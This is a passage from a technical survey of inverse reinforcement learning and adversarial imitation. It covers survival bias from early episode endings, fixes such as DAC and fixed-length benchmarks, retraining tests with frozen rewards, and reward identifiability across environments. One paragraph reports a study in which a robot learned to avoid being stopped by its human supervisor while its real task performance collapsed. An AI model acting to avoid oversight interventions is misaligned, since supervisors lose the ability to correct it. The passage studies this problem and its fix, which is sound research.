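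Lazzati and Metelli do offer an argument for their weights. A common alternative gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, and they show that it favours some policies before anyone has seen the expert. In their example, an agent in one room can stay or move permanently to a second room, where it has two actions. If the agent is very patient, staying in the first room and preferring a particular action in the second is optimal only when three independent rewards fall in one particular order, which happens for one sixth of all rewards. Their own weighting makes every policy equally likely, so each of the four policies in this example gets one quarter.

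Weighting rewards so that all policies are equally likely removes the bias Lazzati and Metelli identified, but the average reward still depends on the weights. Once the observer knows the expert's policy, she averages only over the rewards consistent with it, called the feasible set, and the total weight of other policies no longer affects the result. The result does depend on how weight is spread within the feasible set, and many different spreads would treat all policies equally. Lazzati and Metelli describe their weighting as a mathematical tool, not as a belief about where the expert's reward came from. They also note that policies may no longer be equally likely in a new environment.

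Their simulations used ten-by-ten grids in which the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction after the change. Agents trained on the centroid behaved much like an agent told to match the expert's old pattern of states and actions as closely as the new grid allowed. This confirms that the method replays the expert's actions where it can. It does not show whether the expert would have wanted that, because the agents were compared with a mimic rather than with the best policy for a true reward.

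### Knowing the use in advance

Applying Skalse and colleagues' criterion or the worst-case method requires knowing what the reward will be used for. The drinks example passes or fails depending on whether there is tea, and a policy chosen for the worst case in one new environment may be a poor choice in another. Lazzati and Metelli reply that the intended use is almost always known. Where it is not, they propose outputting a reward and measuring the loss by its distance from the true one, which raises the question of how to measure that distance. The centroid requires less foresight because one can compute it from the expert's behaviour alone, before choosing the new environment.

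Their reply is reasonable for an engineer who wants to move a walking robot from one known floor to another, but less convincing for a reward that developers will reuse with agents and in environments that do not exist yet. If the reward will be used to find optimal policies under all possible dynamics, Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem implies that only rescaling and potential shaping are harmless in general. Demonstrations from a single environment usually leave much more than that undetermined, so the criterion fails unless the observer restricts the possible rewards in advance.

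## Is it enough to correct the bias, or must early endings be removed?

Researchers who agree that a survival bonus can inflate an imitation score disagree about how to fix this. Kostrikov and colleagues keep tasks that can end early and correct the reward so that an agent no longer gains or loses just by ending an episode. The developers of the `imitation` software library think this leaves the bigger problem in place, because the rule that ends an episode already reveals much of what the algorithm is supposed to learn. They want researchers to test algorithms on episodes of fixed length.

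### A learned reward for the end of the episode

Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), does not leave the absorbing state's reward at zero but learns it from the data:

1. Take every episode, the expert's or the agent's, that ended in a terminal state, such as a fall or a finished task. Redirect its last transition to the absorbing state, then append one transition from the absorbing state to itself. Episodes that merely ran out of time stay as they are.
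2. Add an indicator to the description of every state. It is 1 in the absorbing state, where all other entries are 0, and 0 in every other state.
3. Train the discriminator on these extended episodes, so that it also outputs a D for the absorbing state. Turn this D into a reward, r_abs, with the same formula as for any other transition.
4. Count r_abs for ever when computing the return.

From the last step T onwards, the return is then

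r(s_T, a_T) + γr_abs + γ²r_abs + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γr_abs/(1 − γ)

The return is now calculated as if every episode lasted forever. Adding a constant to all rewards, including r_abs, therefore raises every return by the same amount and does not change how policies rank.

The correction removes the detour in the three-state example from the section on survival bonuses. With the extra transition, the expert's episode has three transitions, and the imitator's has five because it goes back to state 1 once.

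| Move | Share in expert's data | Share in imitator's data | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 5/11 | 0.606 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/3 | 1/5 | 5/8 | 0.981 |
| Absorbing state to itself | 1/3 | 1/5 | 5/8 | 0.981 |

With the correction and γ = 0.99, the direct path earns 97.7 and the detour 96.4, whereas the detour earned more without the correction. If the imitator copies the expert exactly, every transition earns 0.693. Going back would lower its return by about one such reward, so it would not gain by ceasing to copy the expert.

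About 96 of the 97.7 comes from the absorbing state, so a small error in r_abs has a large effect on the sum. This may be why it matters in practice how the sum is computed. Kostrikov and colleagues found the closed formula above much less stable than the usual recursive method, which estimates each state's value from its reward and the estimated value of the next state. *RAPID* (2025), which trains a drone to fly fast using its camera, instead reports that recursion through the absorbing state often made training unstable and that computing that state's value by formula helped. *RAPID* learns Q values directly and has no separate discriminator, which may explain the difference.

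Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on two robot-arm tasks. One was the block-reaching task, where GAIL's positive reward had failed despite 600 human demonstrations, and the other required the arm to push one block against another. DAC learned quickly, even though the demonstrations were noisy. The comparison with GAIL may have changed the reward function as well as adding the correction, because the published pseudocode for DAC uses the reward log D − log(1 − D). However, they also ran AIRL's discriminator with and without a learned r_abs, and concluded that a reward that can be positive or negative still needs the correction to stop agents from ending episodes early.

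### Rewards that can take either sign

Jena and colleagues proposed a simpler fix. They leave the absorbing state's reward at zero and use a "neutral" reward, which can be positive or negative. They chose log D − log(1 − D), the formula AIRL already used.

Their argument assumes a perfect discriminator that gives R for the expert's action and −R for any other. One step before the goal, an agent can finish and earn R. If it instead alternates between wrong and right actions for as long as it can, it earns

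−R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ)

This is negative for every discount factor, so finishing is better. Leaving by a wrong exit earns −R on that step, so the agent has no reason to do that either.

Jena and colleagues compared this reward with their own version of DAC on the five grid worlds described earlier.

| Task | DAC | Neutral reward |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.83 | 1.00 |
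| GoToDoor | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| DistShift | 0.76 | 0.97 |

DAC did worst in GoToDoor, where only one of four doors is correct. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the shared absorbing state, because the agent receives the same r_abs afterwards whichever door it opens. Suppose an expert-like step earns 0.69 and r_abs is slightly too high, at 0.79. By opening a wrong door ten steps sooner, the agent then gains about 0.95 and loses only the 0.69 it would have earned for a correct last move. DAC's success rate of 26% is close to what an agent would get by always opening the nearest door.

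The evidence against DAC is limited, since Jena and colleagues replaced its off-policy training with PPO and used only three random seeds. The neutral reward is still biased. In Wang and Li's comparison, the same formula failed completely on Hopper and Walker2d. Jena and colleagues' argument assumes a perfect discriminator, under which the agent can always get some positive reward, but an untrained walker finds almost none and gets the highest return by falling.

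The two fixes can be combined, and a large study by Orsini and colleagues suggests that they should be. They call an explicit absorbing state crucial in tasks of variable length. With that state included, the reward log D − log(1 − D) did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent, and log D was only slightly worse. The positive reward −log(1 − D) did worse on Humanoid and on a task of turning a pen in a simulated hand.

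The exception was human demonstrations, where −log(1 − D) did best. Part of the difficulty was that the people could stop when they considered the task done, whereas every agent had to continue for exactly 200 steps. The human recordings vary in length, and some exceed 200 steps. An agent that opens the door at the expert's pace must still act for the rest of the episode. Orsini and colleagues had only two such tasks and avoid generalizing from them.

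### What the ending gives away

The developers of imitation don't dispute that DAC corrects a bias, but they object that termination rules are designed by hand with the task in mind, and so carry information about the reward that the algorithm should have had to learn. In CartPole and MountainCar, they point out, it is enough to know whether to prolong the episode or end it, which is one bit of information. In their view, DAC merely lets all algorithms exploit this information equally.

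In Hopper, for example, if the expert never falls, its episodes end at the time limit and contain no absorbing state. The agent falls constantly at first, so its data contain many. The discriminator soon gives the absorbing state a low D, say 0.01. Under log D − log(1 − D), r_abs is then −4.6, and a fall brings about −455 in future reward. Under −log(1 − D), r_abs is only 0.01, so the agent gives up nearly all its future reward by falling. With either formula the agent learns to stay up, and it would learn this even from an expert that stood still.

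DAC has therefore replaced the programmer's assumption with a fact learned from the demonstrations. This is an improvement because the same algorithm can now learn to stay upright on Hopper and to finish the task on the robot arm. Avoiding falls is arguably part of what the expert does, but the agent has to learn very little to do it, and a high score on Hopper still doesn't show how much else it learned.

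The leak also affects algorithms that learn from other kinds of data. In DERAIL, Freire and colleagues tested one that learns a reward from judgements about which of two recorded segments is better. In each of their two tests of early ending, every step has the same true reward, and the algorithm compared only segments of equal length, so every comparison was a tie. The algorithm learned nothing and kept the random reward it started with, yet some runs matched the expert, while others did no better than a random policy.

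Christiano and colleagues, who introduced this kind of learning for deep networks in 2017, removed variable-length episodes from their experiments. The imitation library's documentation quotes their reason, which is that human feedback then gives the agent "its only guidance about what it ought to do".

### Running every episode to the same length

By default, the imitation library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or the comparison-based algorithm on a task of variable length. The check does not apply to behavioural cloning, or to DAgger, a variant that keeps asking the expert for new demonstrations, because both learn from single transitions and cannot use the information leaked by when an episode ends.

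Users can switch the check off, but the developers will not tune their algorithms for variable-length tasks, because they wouldn't regard a better score there as progress. They accept three reasons for switching it off. A researcher may want to study the bias itself, or a programmer may only need to know that the code runs. The third reason is that a task has a trivial ending and a complicated goal, such as a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube without falling over. The robot learns very little about solving the cube from knowing that it shouldn't fall. Even then, the developers want the researcher to disclose the leak prominently. *imitation* (2022), the paper that presents the library, also advises against variable-length tasks because they have confounded earlier evaluations.

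Most tasks are easy to convert to fixed-length episodes. After a fall, for example, the simulator can keep running with the robot on the floor until step 1,000. A constant reward then gives every policy the same return, so an agent can learn only from differences in reward between steps.

The same developers maintain seals, a set of converted tasks. According to the *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020), seals removes episode boundaries and other unintended sources of reward information, such as a score visible to the agent. It also ensures that the agent can observe everything the true reward depends on. The conversion is incomplete for Atari video games. According to the project's page, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, these games now have constant length, but most still show the score.

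seals also includes DERAIL's diagnostic tasks. Freire and colleagues designed each one to test a single ability or a single common flaw, and kept them small enough to run quickly. Apart from the two tests of early ending, they have no terminal states. In one, the agent has to reach the centre of a small grid and stay there, although 20 of the 22 numbers it observes are random noise. In another, it moves along at a constant speed and has to adjust its height to follow a parabola.

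These tasks revealed differences that an informative ending had hidden. Two GAIL implementations had matched the expert when staying was right, but one did significantly worse than the other on four of the fixed-length tasks, including the noisy grid and the parabola.

Fixed-length episodes also have disadvantages. The developers of imitation concede that early endings speed up training, since they skip the part of an episode where the agent's actions no longer matter. Some tasks also do end early in practice. A drone that has hit a wall cannot fly on until step 1,000, so whoever trains it needs an algorithm that handles crashes correctly. A benchmark without early endings would not reveal that an algorithm has a strong survival bias, which might then leave a robot arm hovering next to its block. DAC's correction is therefore better for training a robot that has to work, while fixed length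 is better for finding out what an algorithm has learned from the expert.

### The choice in recent work

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on either practice. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use both in the same paper. They had a language model propose formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward, trained a policy with each formula, and kept those that brought the policy's behaviour closest to the expert's. After 200 candidates, the best was, when written in terms of D,

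D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²)

This gives 0.001 for D = 0.1, 0.25 for D = 0.5 and 0.89 for D = 0.9. The reward is always positive, like GAIL's, but is close to zero for steps that look unlike the expert's. On the game used for the search, a small version of *Space Invaders*, it raised the normalized score by 12.5% over GAIL.

Chirra and colleagues fixed every episode at 1,000 steps for their simulated robots, but they let the length of the games vary because fixing it made performance much worse. They do not explain why performance dropped. Either the agents had been relying on the endings, or the extra steps after a lost game wasted training time.

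The formulas rank differently in the two groups of tasks. In the games, where losing ends the episode, log D and log D − log(1 − D) did badly, and Chirra and colleagues suspect that their mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to lose quickly. On the fixed-length robot tasks, log D − log(1 − D) did slightly better than GAIL's reward and had a slightly higher median score than the new formula. The games differ from the robot tasks in many other ways, so the endings may not explain the whole change. The new formula's good results on the robot tasks show that it offers more than a survival bonus, which would have been useless in episodes of fixed length.

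Other recent papers keep the endings and choose the sign of the reward by hand. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) uses AIRL to train simulated drivers, whose episodes end if they crash or leave the road. As the discriminator gets better at recognizing simulated driving, the rewards become more negative and drivers have less reason to avoid a crash. The paper therefore adds an offset that brings the average reward to a chosen target. If the average is −2.2 and the target is 0.5, every step earns an extra 2.7. The offset is meant to discourage crashing, since a driver who crashes stops receiving it. For the same reason, it is not potential shaping, though the paper describes it as a form of reward shaping.

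*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) covers the opposite case, robot tasks that end on success. It describes how to bound the learned reward from above and subtract that bound, so that every step earns a negative reward and the robot has no incentive to delay finishing.

Both adjustments make sense for someone who wants a safe driver or a robot that completes its job. They also support the argument of imitation's developers, because in each case a person who knew whether ending was good or bad supplied that information. A low crash rate in the driving simulator is partly due to the chosen target, not only to what AIRL learned from human drivers.

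### Checking a particular result

The constant-reward comparison that Jena and colleagues ran on their grid worlds can be run on any task with early endings. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) includes a test of this kind. It fine-tunes a robot's policy using times when a human supervisor stopped the robot. When each stop ended the episode, the robot learned to avoid being stopped even with the reward for interventions fixed at zero, because a stop cut it off from all its other rewards. Interventions fell, but the robot's success rate at its actual task collapsed. The paper fixes this by treating a stop as a break in the recording. The episode still ends, but the training algorithm counts the estimated value of the state that would have come next.

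For DAC, a constant reward is too weak a baseline. If the absorbing state earns the same constant as every other state, every policy earns the same return, and the baseline leaves out the information that DAC gets from endings. A better baseline would be a discriminator whose only input is the indicator for the absorbing state. It could learn only whether the expert's episodes end. Any advantage of the full discriminator over this one would have to come from the rest of the demonstrations.

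The researcher can also run the same task with fixed-length episodes. If the agent still does well, early endings were not essential. A lower score is harder to interpret, because longer episodes may slow training under any reward. Training another agent on the true reward, with and without early endings, would show how much of the drop comes from slower training.

Finally, the algorithm should be tested, with the same reward formula and settings, on a task in which ending early is right. DERAIL's test with a reward of −1 per step takes little computing time, while Kostrikov and colleagues' robot-arm task is more realistic. An algorithm that learns to walk but never finishes the arm task was probably relying on a built-in preference for long episodes. If it succeeds at both, it must have learned from the demonstrations at least whether the expert wanted the episode to end.

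## Can the learned reward train a new agent?

The checks in the last section score a policy that trained alongside its reward. The retraining test is meant to show what the reward itself contributes. A researcher freezes the learned reward, trains a new agent on it from random starting weights in the same environment, and scores that agent on the true reward. The new agent gets no demonstrations, no further reward updates and nothing from the first agent's policy, so it can only do well by following the frozen reward or by exploiting something in the environment, such as an informative episode ending.

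### A moving reward and a frozen one

During reward learning, the first agent and the reward change together. Suppose the reward is mistakenly high when the robot lies on its back and kicks. Once the first agent finds that posture, the next discriminator update labels those steps as the agent's, and their reward falls. The agent loses a few rounds of training. But if the reward is also too high for a posture that the first agent never tries, training doesn't correct the mistake.

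A new agent begins with random movements, which the first agent stopped making long before its training ended. By the end of that training, the reward may no longer distinguish clumsy movements from much worse ones. Fu and colleagues reused older samples in AIRL to limit this forgetting. The reward is also no longer updated, so if the new agent reaches a posture with a mistakenly high reward, the error remains and more training only makes the agent better at collecting that reward.

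### More practice, worse rewards

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, devoted a study to this test, which earlier work had mostly covered in a few paragraphs. Their rewards came from preference comparisons, not from demonstrations. In each round the first agent practised on the current reward, a program compared pairs of short recordings of its behaviour, and a network learned a reward that would explain the program's answers. If the true rewards in two recordings add up to R₁ and R₂, the program preferred the first with probability

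exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

so a recording that was better by 2 won 88% of the time. The results carry over to IRL only by analogy, but in both cases the reward and the agent take turns adapting, and the agent's behaviour largely determines which states the reward learns about.

The first experiment used HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early, so a survival bonus is useless. McKinney and colleagues varied how much the first agent practised, up to 8 million steps in total, but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each amount of practice, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each final reward, using the same algorithm as for the first agent. More practice raised the first agent's score but lowered the new agents' scores, so choosing the setting with the highest first-agent score would have selected the rewards that were worst for training new agents.

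The recordings may explain this effect. With 8 million steps of practice, most of them showed an agent that already ran well, while with 1 million they ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward network fitted the differences among good runs and learned little about getting from bad running to good, which a new agent has to do first. They did not test this directly, for example by adding poor recordings to the 8-million-step data. The effect did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach a corner. They suggest that in such a small world the first agent either finds the best policy or fails completely, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

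### False rewards in an unvisited room

A larger grid showed more clearly how retraining can fail. A wall with a narrow gap divided its 20 by 20 squares into an inner and an outer room, and the true reward favoured staying in the inner room. The first agent usually stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and the network could give the squares there almost any reward. Some received a higher reward than any square in the inner room. McKinney and colleagues call these high rewards "reward delusions".

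In this grid, they computed a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training a new agent, which could have missed a false reward by exploring too little. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than their first agents, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its first agent. The first agents scored about the same with one network or five, so the difference showed only in the new policies.

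Each of the five networks learned from its own random resample of the comparisons. Where the data contain information about a square, the networks roughly agree. Elsewhere their errors differ and partly cancel when averaged. If the errors in 200 unvisited squares were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would be about 2.7 on average. Averaging five networks would reduce it to about 1.2, which is less likely to exceed the rewards inside. The averaged reward still contains no information about the outer room, so it would be a poor guide to which squares there are better. McKinney and colleagues report the benefit only for the grid and warn that it may not carry over to larger problems.

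### Learned from demonstrations, useless to a new agent

Retraining has also failed with rewards learned from demonstrations. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) divided the reward for a simulated robot arm into two parts. They assumed that the reward for the task, such as closing a drawer, was known. The algorithm had to learn the other part from an expert. They call this part common sense, and it describes how the arm should move in any task. In one version the target was a hand speed of 0.8, and in the other it was an action size of 3. The reward fell as the speed or action size moved away from its target.

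They added the known task reward r_task to AIRL's discriminator, so that it learned only the remaining part f:

D = exp(f + r_task) / (exp(f + r_task) + π(a|s))

One experiment used 60,000 expert trajectories for a task that required reaching past a wall. The first agent learned both the task and the expert's way of moving. A new agent trained on the task reward r_task plus the frozen learned reward f learned the task but not the way of moving, although the task and target position were the same. Two other tasks gave similar results. For hand speed, the correlation between the learned and the true common-sense reward was only 0.18.

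The low correlation alone would not explain the failure. With perfect training, f + r_task would equal log π(a|s) for the expert's policy, as in ordinary AIRL, so f would equal log π(a|s) − r_task. This f need not resemble the true common-sense reward, but the sum f + r_task would still reward copying the expert, and an entropy-regularized agent could learn the behaviour from it. Training must therefore have been imperfect, or the new agent must have failed to optimize the reward.

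A difference in how f was weighted for the two agents may have contributed. For the first agent, Glazer and colleagues multiplied f by the agent's current task reward as a fraction of its maximum, so f had little influence until the agent was doing the task well. The new agent received f at full weight from the start of training, when its movements were still random. This cannot be the whole explanation, because retraining worked in the later experiments despite the same change in weighting.

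In those experiments, Glazer and colleagues varied the demonstrations. They first used 10,000 trajectories from each of five experts on the same task, with a different target position for each expert. New agents given new target positions reached 82% to 93% of the desired hand speed and 90% to 92% of the desired action size. The total of 50,000 trajectories was smaller than before, so more data can't explain the improvement. But on other tasks, the same rewards produced only 20% to 50% of the desired speed.

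They then learned one common-sense reward from six tasks with five targets each and tested it on a task absent from the demonstrations.

| Agent on the unseen task | Hand speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, trained on the full true reward | 0.81 | 2.95 |
| Trained on the task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 |
| Trained on the task reward plus the learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 2.75 |

The learned reward closed about three quarters of the gap in speed and 86% of the gap in action size, and the agents still completed the task in at least 98.9% of attempts. The correlation with the true common-sense reward rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. Glazer and colleagues explain that a reward shared by many tasks cannot rely on the peculiarities of one. Agents trained on varied tasks also visit more varied states, which would help for the reason McKinney and colleagues give. The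 experiment does not separate the two explanations.

In the table's second row, an agent with no common-sense reward moved at 40% of the desired speed. The rewards learned from a single task that gave 20% to 50% on other tasks were therefore probably contributing little or nothing on those tasks.

### A reward that stops changing

*f-IRL* reports successful retraining with much less data. Ni and colleagues learned a reward for each of four simulated robots from a single expert trajectory, froze it, and used it to train new agents until their performance stopped improving. The table gives each agent's true return as a share of the expert's. The *f-IRL* numbers are averages over three versions of the method, which differ in how they measure the distance between the states the expert visits and those the agent visits.

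| Reward and agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f-IRL*, first agent | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| *f-IRL*, new agent | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, first agent | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, new agent | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The new agents did about as well as the first ones, and on Ant they did better, perhaps because a fixed reward is easier to learn from than a changing one. AIRL scored −0.03 in the same test on HalfCheetah, the only task on which Ni and colleagues tried it. Their version of AIRL had imitated poorly, so this failure is weak evidence of what happens after good imitation.

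Ni and colleagues explain the success by the way the method updates its reward. *f-IRL* also trains a discriminator, but only to estimate how much more often the expert visits each state than the agent does. A separate network holds the reward. In the version based on the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, its parameters θ change according to

change in θ ∝ cov(Σ expert's frequency / agent's frequency, Σ ∇r_θ(s))

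where both sums run over the states of a trajectory and the covariance runs over the agent's trajectories. The update raises the reward for states on trajectories that pass through places the agent visits too rarely.

For example, an episode might have a single choice between rooms A and B, with the expert choosing B three times out of four. If the rewards are equal, an entropy-regularized agent chooses each room half the time. The ratio of the expert's visits to the agent's is then 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, so the update lowers A's reward and raises B's. The updates stop when the agent also chooses B three times out of four. At that point both ratios are 1 and the covariance is zero, but B's reward is still higher by log 3, or about 1.10. A new agent trained on these rewards will also choose B three times out of four. GAIL can reach the same behaviour, but its ideal final reward is the same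 for both rooms, so a new agent trained on it would choose each room half the time.

This argument assumes that the agent fully adapts to each reward before the next update. But Ni and colleagues continued training the previous policy, for only ten episodes between updates. They also changed the reward one small step at a time and penalized large weights in the reward network, either of which may have limited false high rewards.

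By the same reasoning, they say AIRL's reward should be reusable, but they also point out that its f depends on the current policy until training has converged. If an AIRL run stops early, the learned reward can therefore be partly fitted to the first agent's remaining faults. This may have happened in Glazer and colleagues' single-task experiment.

### New starting points and new goals

A new agent may also have to start somewhere the expert never was. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an agent that was a point on a plane and had five steps to reach a goal in the middle. Four demonstrations approached the goal from different directions. All the methods compared learned state-only rewards and trained their agents with PPO. The table gives the final distance from the goal, so lower is better.

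| Method | First agent | New agent, same starts | New agent, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BC-IRL* | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| *f-IRL* | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning is an older maximum-entropy method that uses sampled trajectories to adjust its reward. Its first agent ended exactly at the goal, but its new agents ended further away than those of any other method, even from familiar starting points. The methods used the same form of reward and the same policy algorithm, so neither can explain this difference. *f-IRL* passed the test from familiar starting points, which agrees with Ni and colleagues' own results, but failed from new ones. AIRL's average of 0.53 is unreliable because it comes from three runs and has a standard error of 0.78.

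AIRL's reward was high along the four demonstrated paths, which formed an X, and uniformly low everywhere else. A new agent that started between the arms of the X had no indication of which way to go. Further training can solve this problem, whereas further training on a false high reward would have taken the agents further from the goal. New agents had 5 million steps in the main test. With 15 million, those trained on AIRL's reward eventually found the highest reward, at the centre of the X, and came within 0.08 of the goal.

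*BC-IRL* judges a reward by what an agent learns from it:

1. The policy takes one PPO step on the current reward.
2. The algorithm compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's, in states from the demonstrations.
3. It calculates how a small change in the reward would have changed the PPO step, and adjusts the reward so that the step would have brought the policy closer to the expert.

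In the plane, this produced a reward that rises towards the goal from every side. Szot and colleagues attribute this to the agent's exploration, since the reward has to be informative wherever the agent goes during training. But AIRL's discriminator also trains on explored states, so exploration cannot be the only cause. The discriminator only has to recognize that a state is not the expert's, and a uniformly low reward is enough for that, whereas *BC-IRL*'s reward has to improve the policy's next update.

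A simulated robot arm gave similar results. Szot and colleagues provided 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube 20 centimetres wide. New agents trained for goals in that cube succeeded in 100% of episodes with *BC-IRL*'s reward and 96% with AIRL's. In a 40-centimetre cube, with eight times the volume, the rates were 100% and 94%. In a 55-centimetre cube, with about 21 times the original volume, they were 76% and 34%. Without retraining, the first agents' policies succeeded in 48% of episodes in the largest cube for *BC-IRL* and 38% for AIRL, so AIRL's reward was no more useful there than its policy.

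The studies offer several partial explanations for why some rewards can train a new agent and others cannot. McKinney and colleagues varied only how much the first agent practiced and found that more practice made the reward worse. In Glazer and colleagues' experiments, more varied demonstrations improved the reward, and Szot and colleagues' comparison shows that the learning method also matters. None of these studies measured how much its factor would matter in the others' experiments. All four robots in Ni and colleagues' retraining tests had to perform the same movement shown in the single demonstration, so their high scores do not conflict with *f-IRL*'s failure from new starting points.

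### Training a new language model

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied the test to small language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then inferred a reward from the models' outputs by requiring it to score the fine-tuned model's non-toxic answers above the original model's toxic answers to the same prompts. The inferred rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. They report that new models fine-tuned on these rewards performed comparably or better on toxicity benchmarks.

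The result is encouraging but easier to achieve than retraining a robot. The inference compared answers already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, and that sorting largely revealed what the reward was about. An observer who did not know the purpose of the fine-tuning would not have known how to sort them. The new models also started from pretrained weights and could already write normal sentences, so they did not need the reward to teach them to write.

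A reward model's accuracy on ordinary text may also overstate how well its reward works for training another model. McKinney and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward model predicted human preferences less accurately for answers it scored more highly, which are the answers that training makes more common.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward together with a language model on experts' written reasoning. Using the reward to choose the best of 16 candidate answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points. This shows that the reward can rank them, but it is a less demanding test than training a new model, which would involve a long search for text that the reward overrates.

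### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

A new agent can fail even when the reward is exactly right. In another experiment by Ni and colleagues, a point had 30 steps to cross a room and reach a small goal worth a reward of 1. Two other corners were worth 0.1 each. Agents trained on this true reward always ended up at one of the lesser corners because they explored too little. A researcher should therefore also train an agent on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps, before blaming a learned reward for a failure.

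A reward can also pass this test without capturing the expert's aims. The short-sighted reward from earlier sections, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, passes because a new entropy-regularized agent trained on it will choose each action exactly as often as the expert did. This reward fails when the dynamics change and the expert's old actions no longer work.

Freezing the reward does not remove a survival bonus either, so researchers still need to compare the learned reward with a constant one on tasks that can end early. In a rough version of this comparison on Hopper, an agent that stands still for a full episode earns about 28% of what Ni and colleagues' expert earned, while their new agents earned 93%. On HalfCheetah, a constant reward gives no guidance, so their new agents' success must have come from differences in reward between states.

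## Does the reward hold when the dynamics change?

The transfer test repeats the retraining test under changed dynamics. It is the strictest practical test, because a reward that only records the expert's choices no longer guarantees a good score.

In AIRL's experiment, a reward learned from demonstrations in a single environment partly transferred to a disabled ant, but the theory behind AIRL requires the true reward to depend only on the state. Without that assumption, the observer has to see the expert in more than one environment, and the number of environments and how much they differ both matter.

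### Two environments can be enough

Behavior in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that adding behavior from a suitable second environment can determine these numbers up to a single constant.

The earlier example with swapped actions shows how this works. Let i be the immediate reward for taking action a instead of b, and let d be how much more the goal is worth than the other state. In the original environment a leads to the goal, and the expert's choices show that a is better by 0.9. After the swap b leads to the goal, and her choices show that b is better by 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the observer has two equations:

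i + 0.9d = 0.9

i − 0.9d = −0.9

Adding them gives i = 0, so d = 1. The expert wants the goal and doesn't care which action gets her there.

In larger problems, the observer writes the reward twice, once from each environment, using the single-environment formula. Both expressions describe the same reward, so

v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) − λ log π₁(a|s)

The observer knows the right side from the expert's two policies. The value functions v₁ and v₂ contribute two unknowns per state, and each state-action pair gives one equation.

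Cao and colleagues' condition for a unique solution was hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test. The test puts the coefficients of the unknowns in a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations. With |S| states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1, where the 1 is subtracted for the undetermined constant.

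The smallest experiment had 18 states and five actions, which gives 90 equations for 36 unknowns. In 100 random draws of the transition probabilities, the system of equations always had rank 35, as required. Two versions of a 100-square grid also had the required rank. The agent moved to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time in one version and 20% in the other.

Two experts in the same environment can also be enough to identify the reward if their discount factors differ. Rolland and colleagues show that this works when constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected next value never depends on the action. Under the same condition, one expert is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. An observer who doubts that the reward has this form could therefore look for a second expert with a different discount factor, though she would have to know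 both factors.

### What further environments cannot reveal

Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many environments the observer uses. Suppose a sailor gains 5 units of reward whenever the wind blows from the north. She cannot change the wind, so she sails just as she would without that reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes a variable like the wind, whose changes depend only on its own past. This holds even if the wind pushes the boat around and behaves differently in every environment.

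This ignorance does no harm as long as the new agent cannot control the wind either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to a particular new environment. Every reward that fits the old demonstrations will train an optimal agent in the new environment if and only if watching the expert there would add no information about the reward.

An experiment tested the weaker condition on a grid with wind, where a state consists of a position and a wind direction. After four experts had acted under different wind distributions, further experts added no information about the reward. The recovered reward still differed from the true one by more than a constant, yet it produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

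A model of a company's investments gave a similar result. The company chooses how much to invest, but random shocks determine its productivity. With 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, so two environments did not determine the reward. The weaker condition still held for a third environment whose shocks were 15 to 30 times as large. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the same two environments determined all three weights exactly.

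### Environments that are too alike

The rank test assumes that the observer knows the expert's policies exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, she may learn almost nothing about the reward even if the two environments pass the test.

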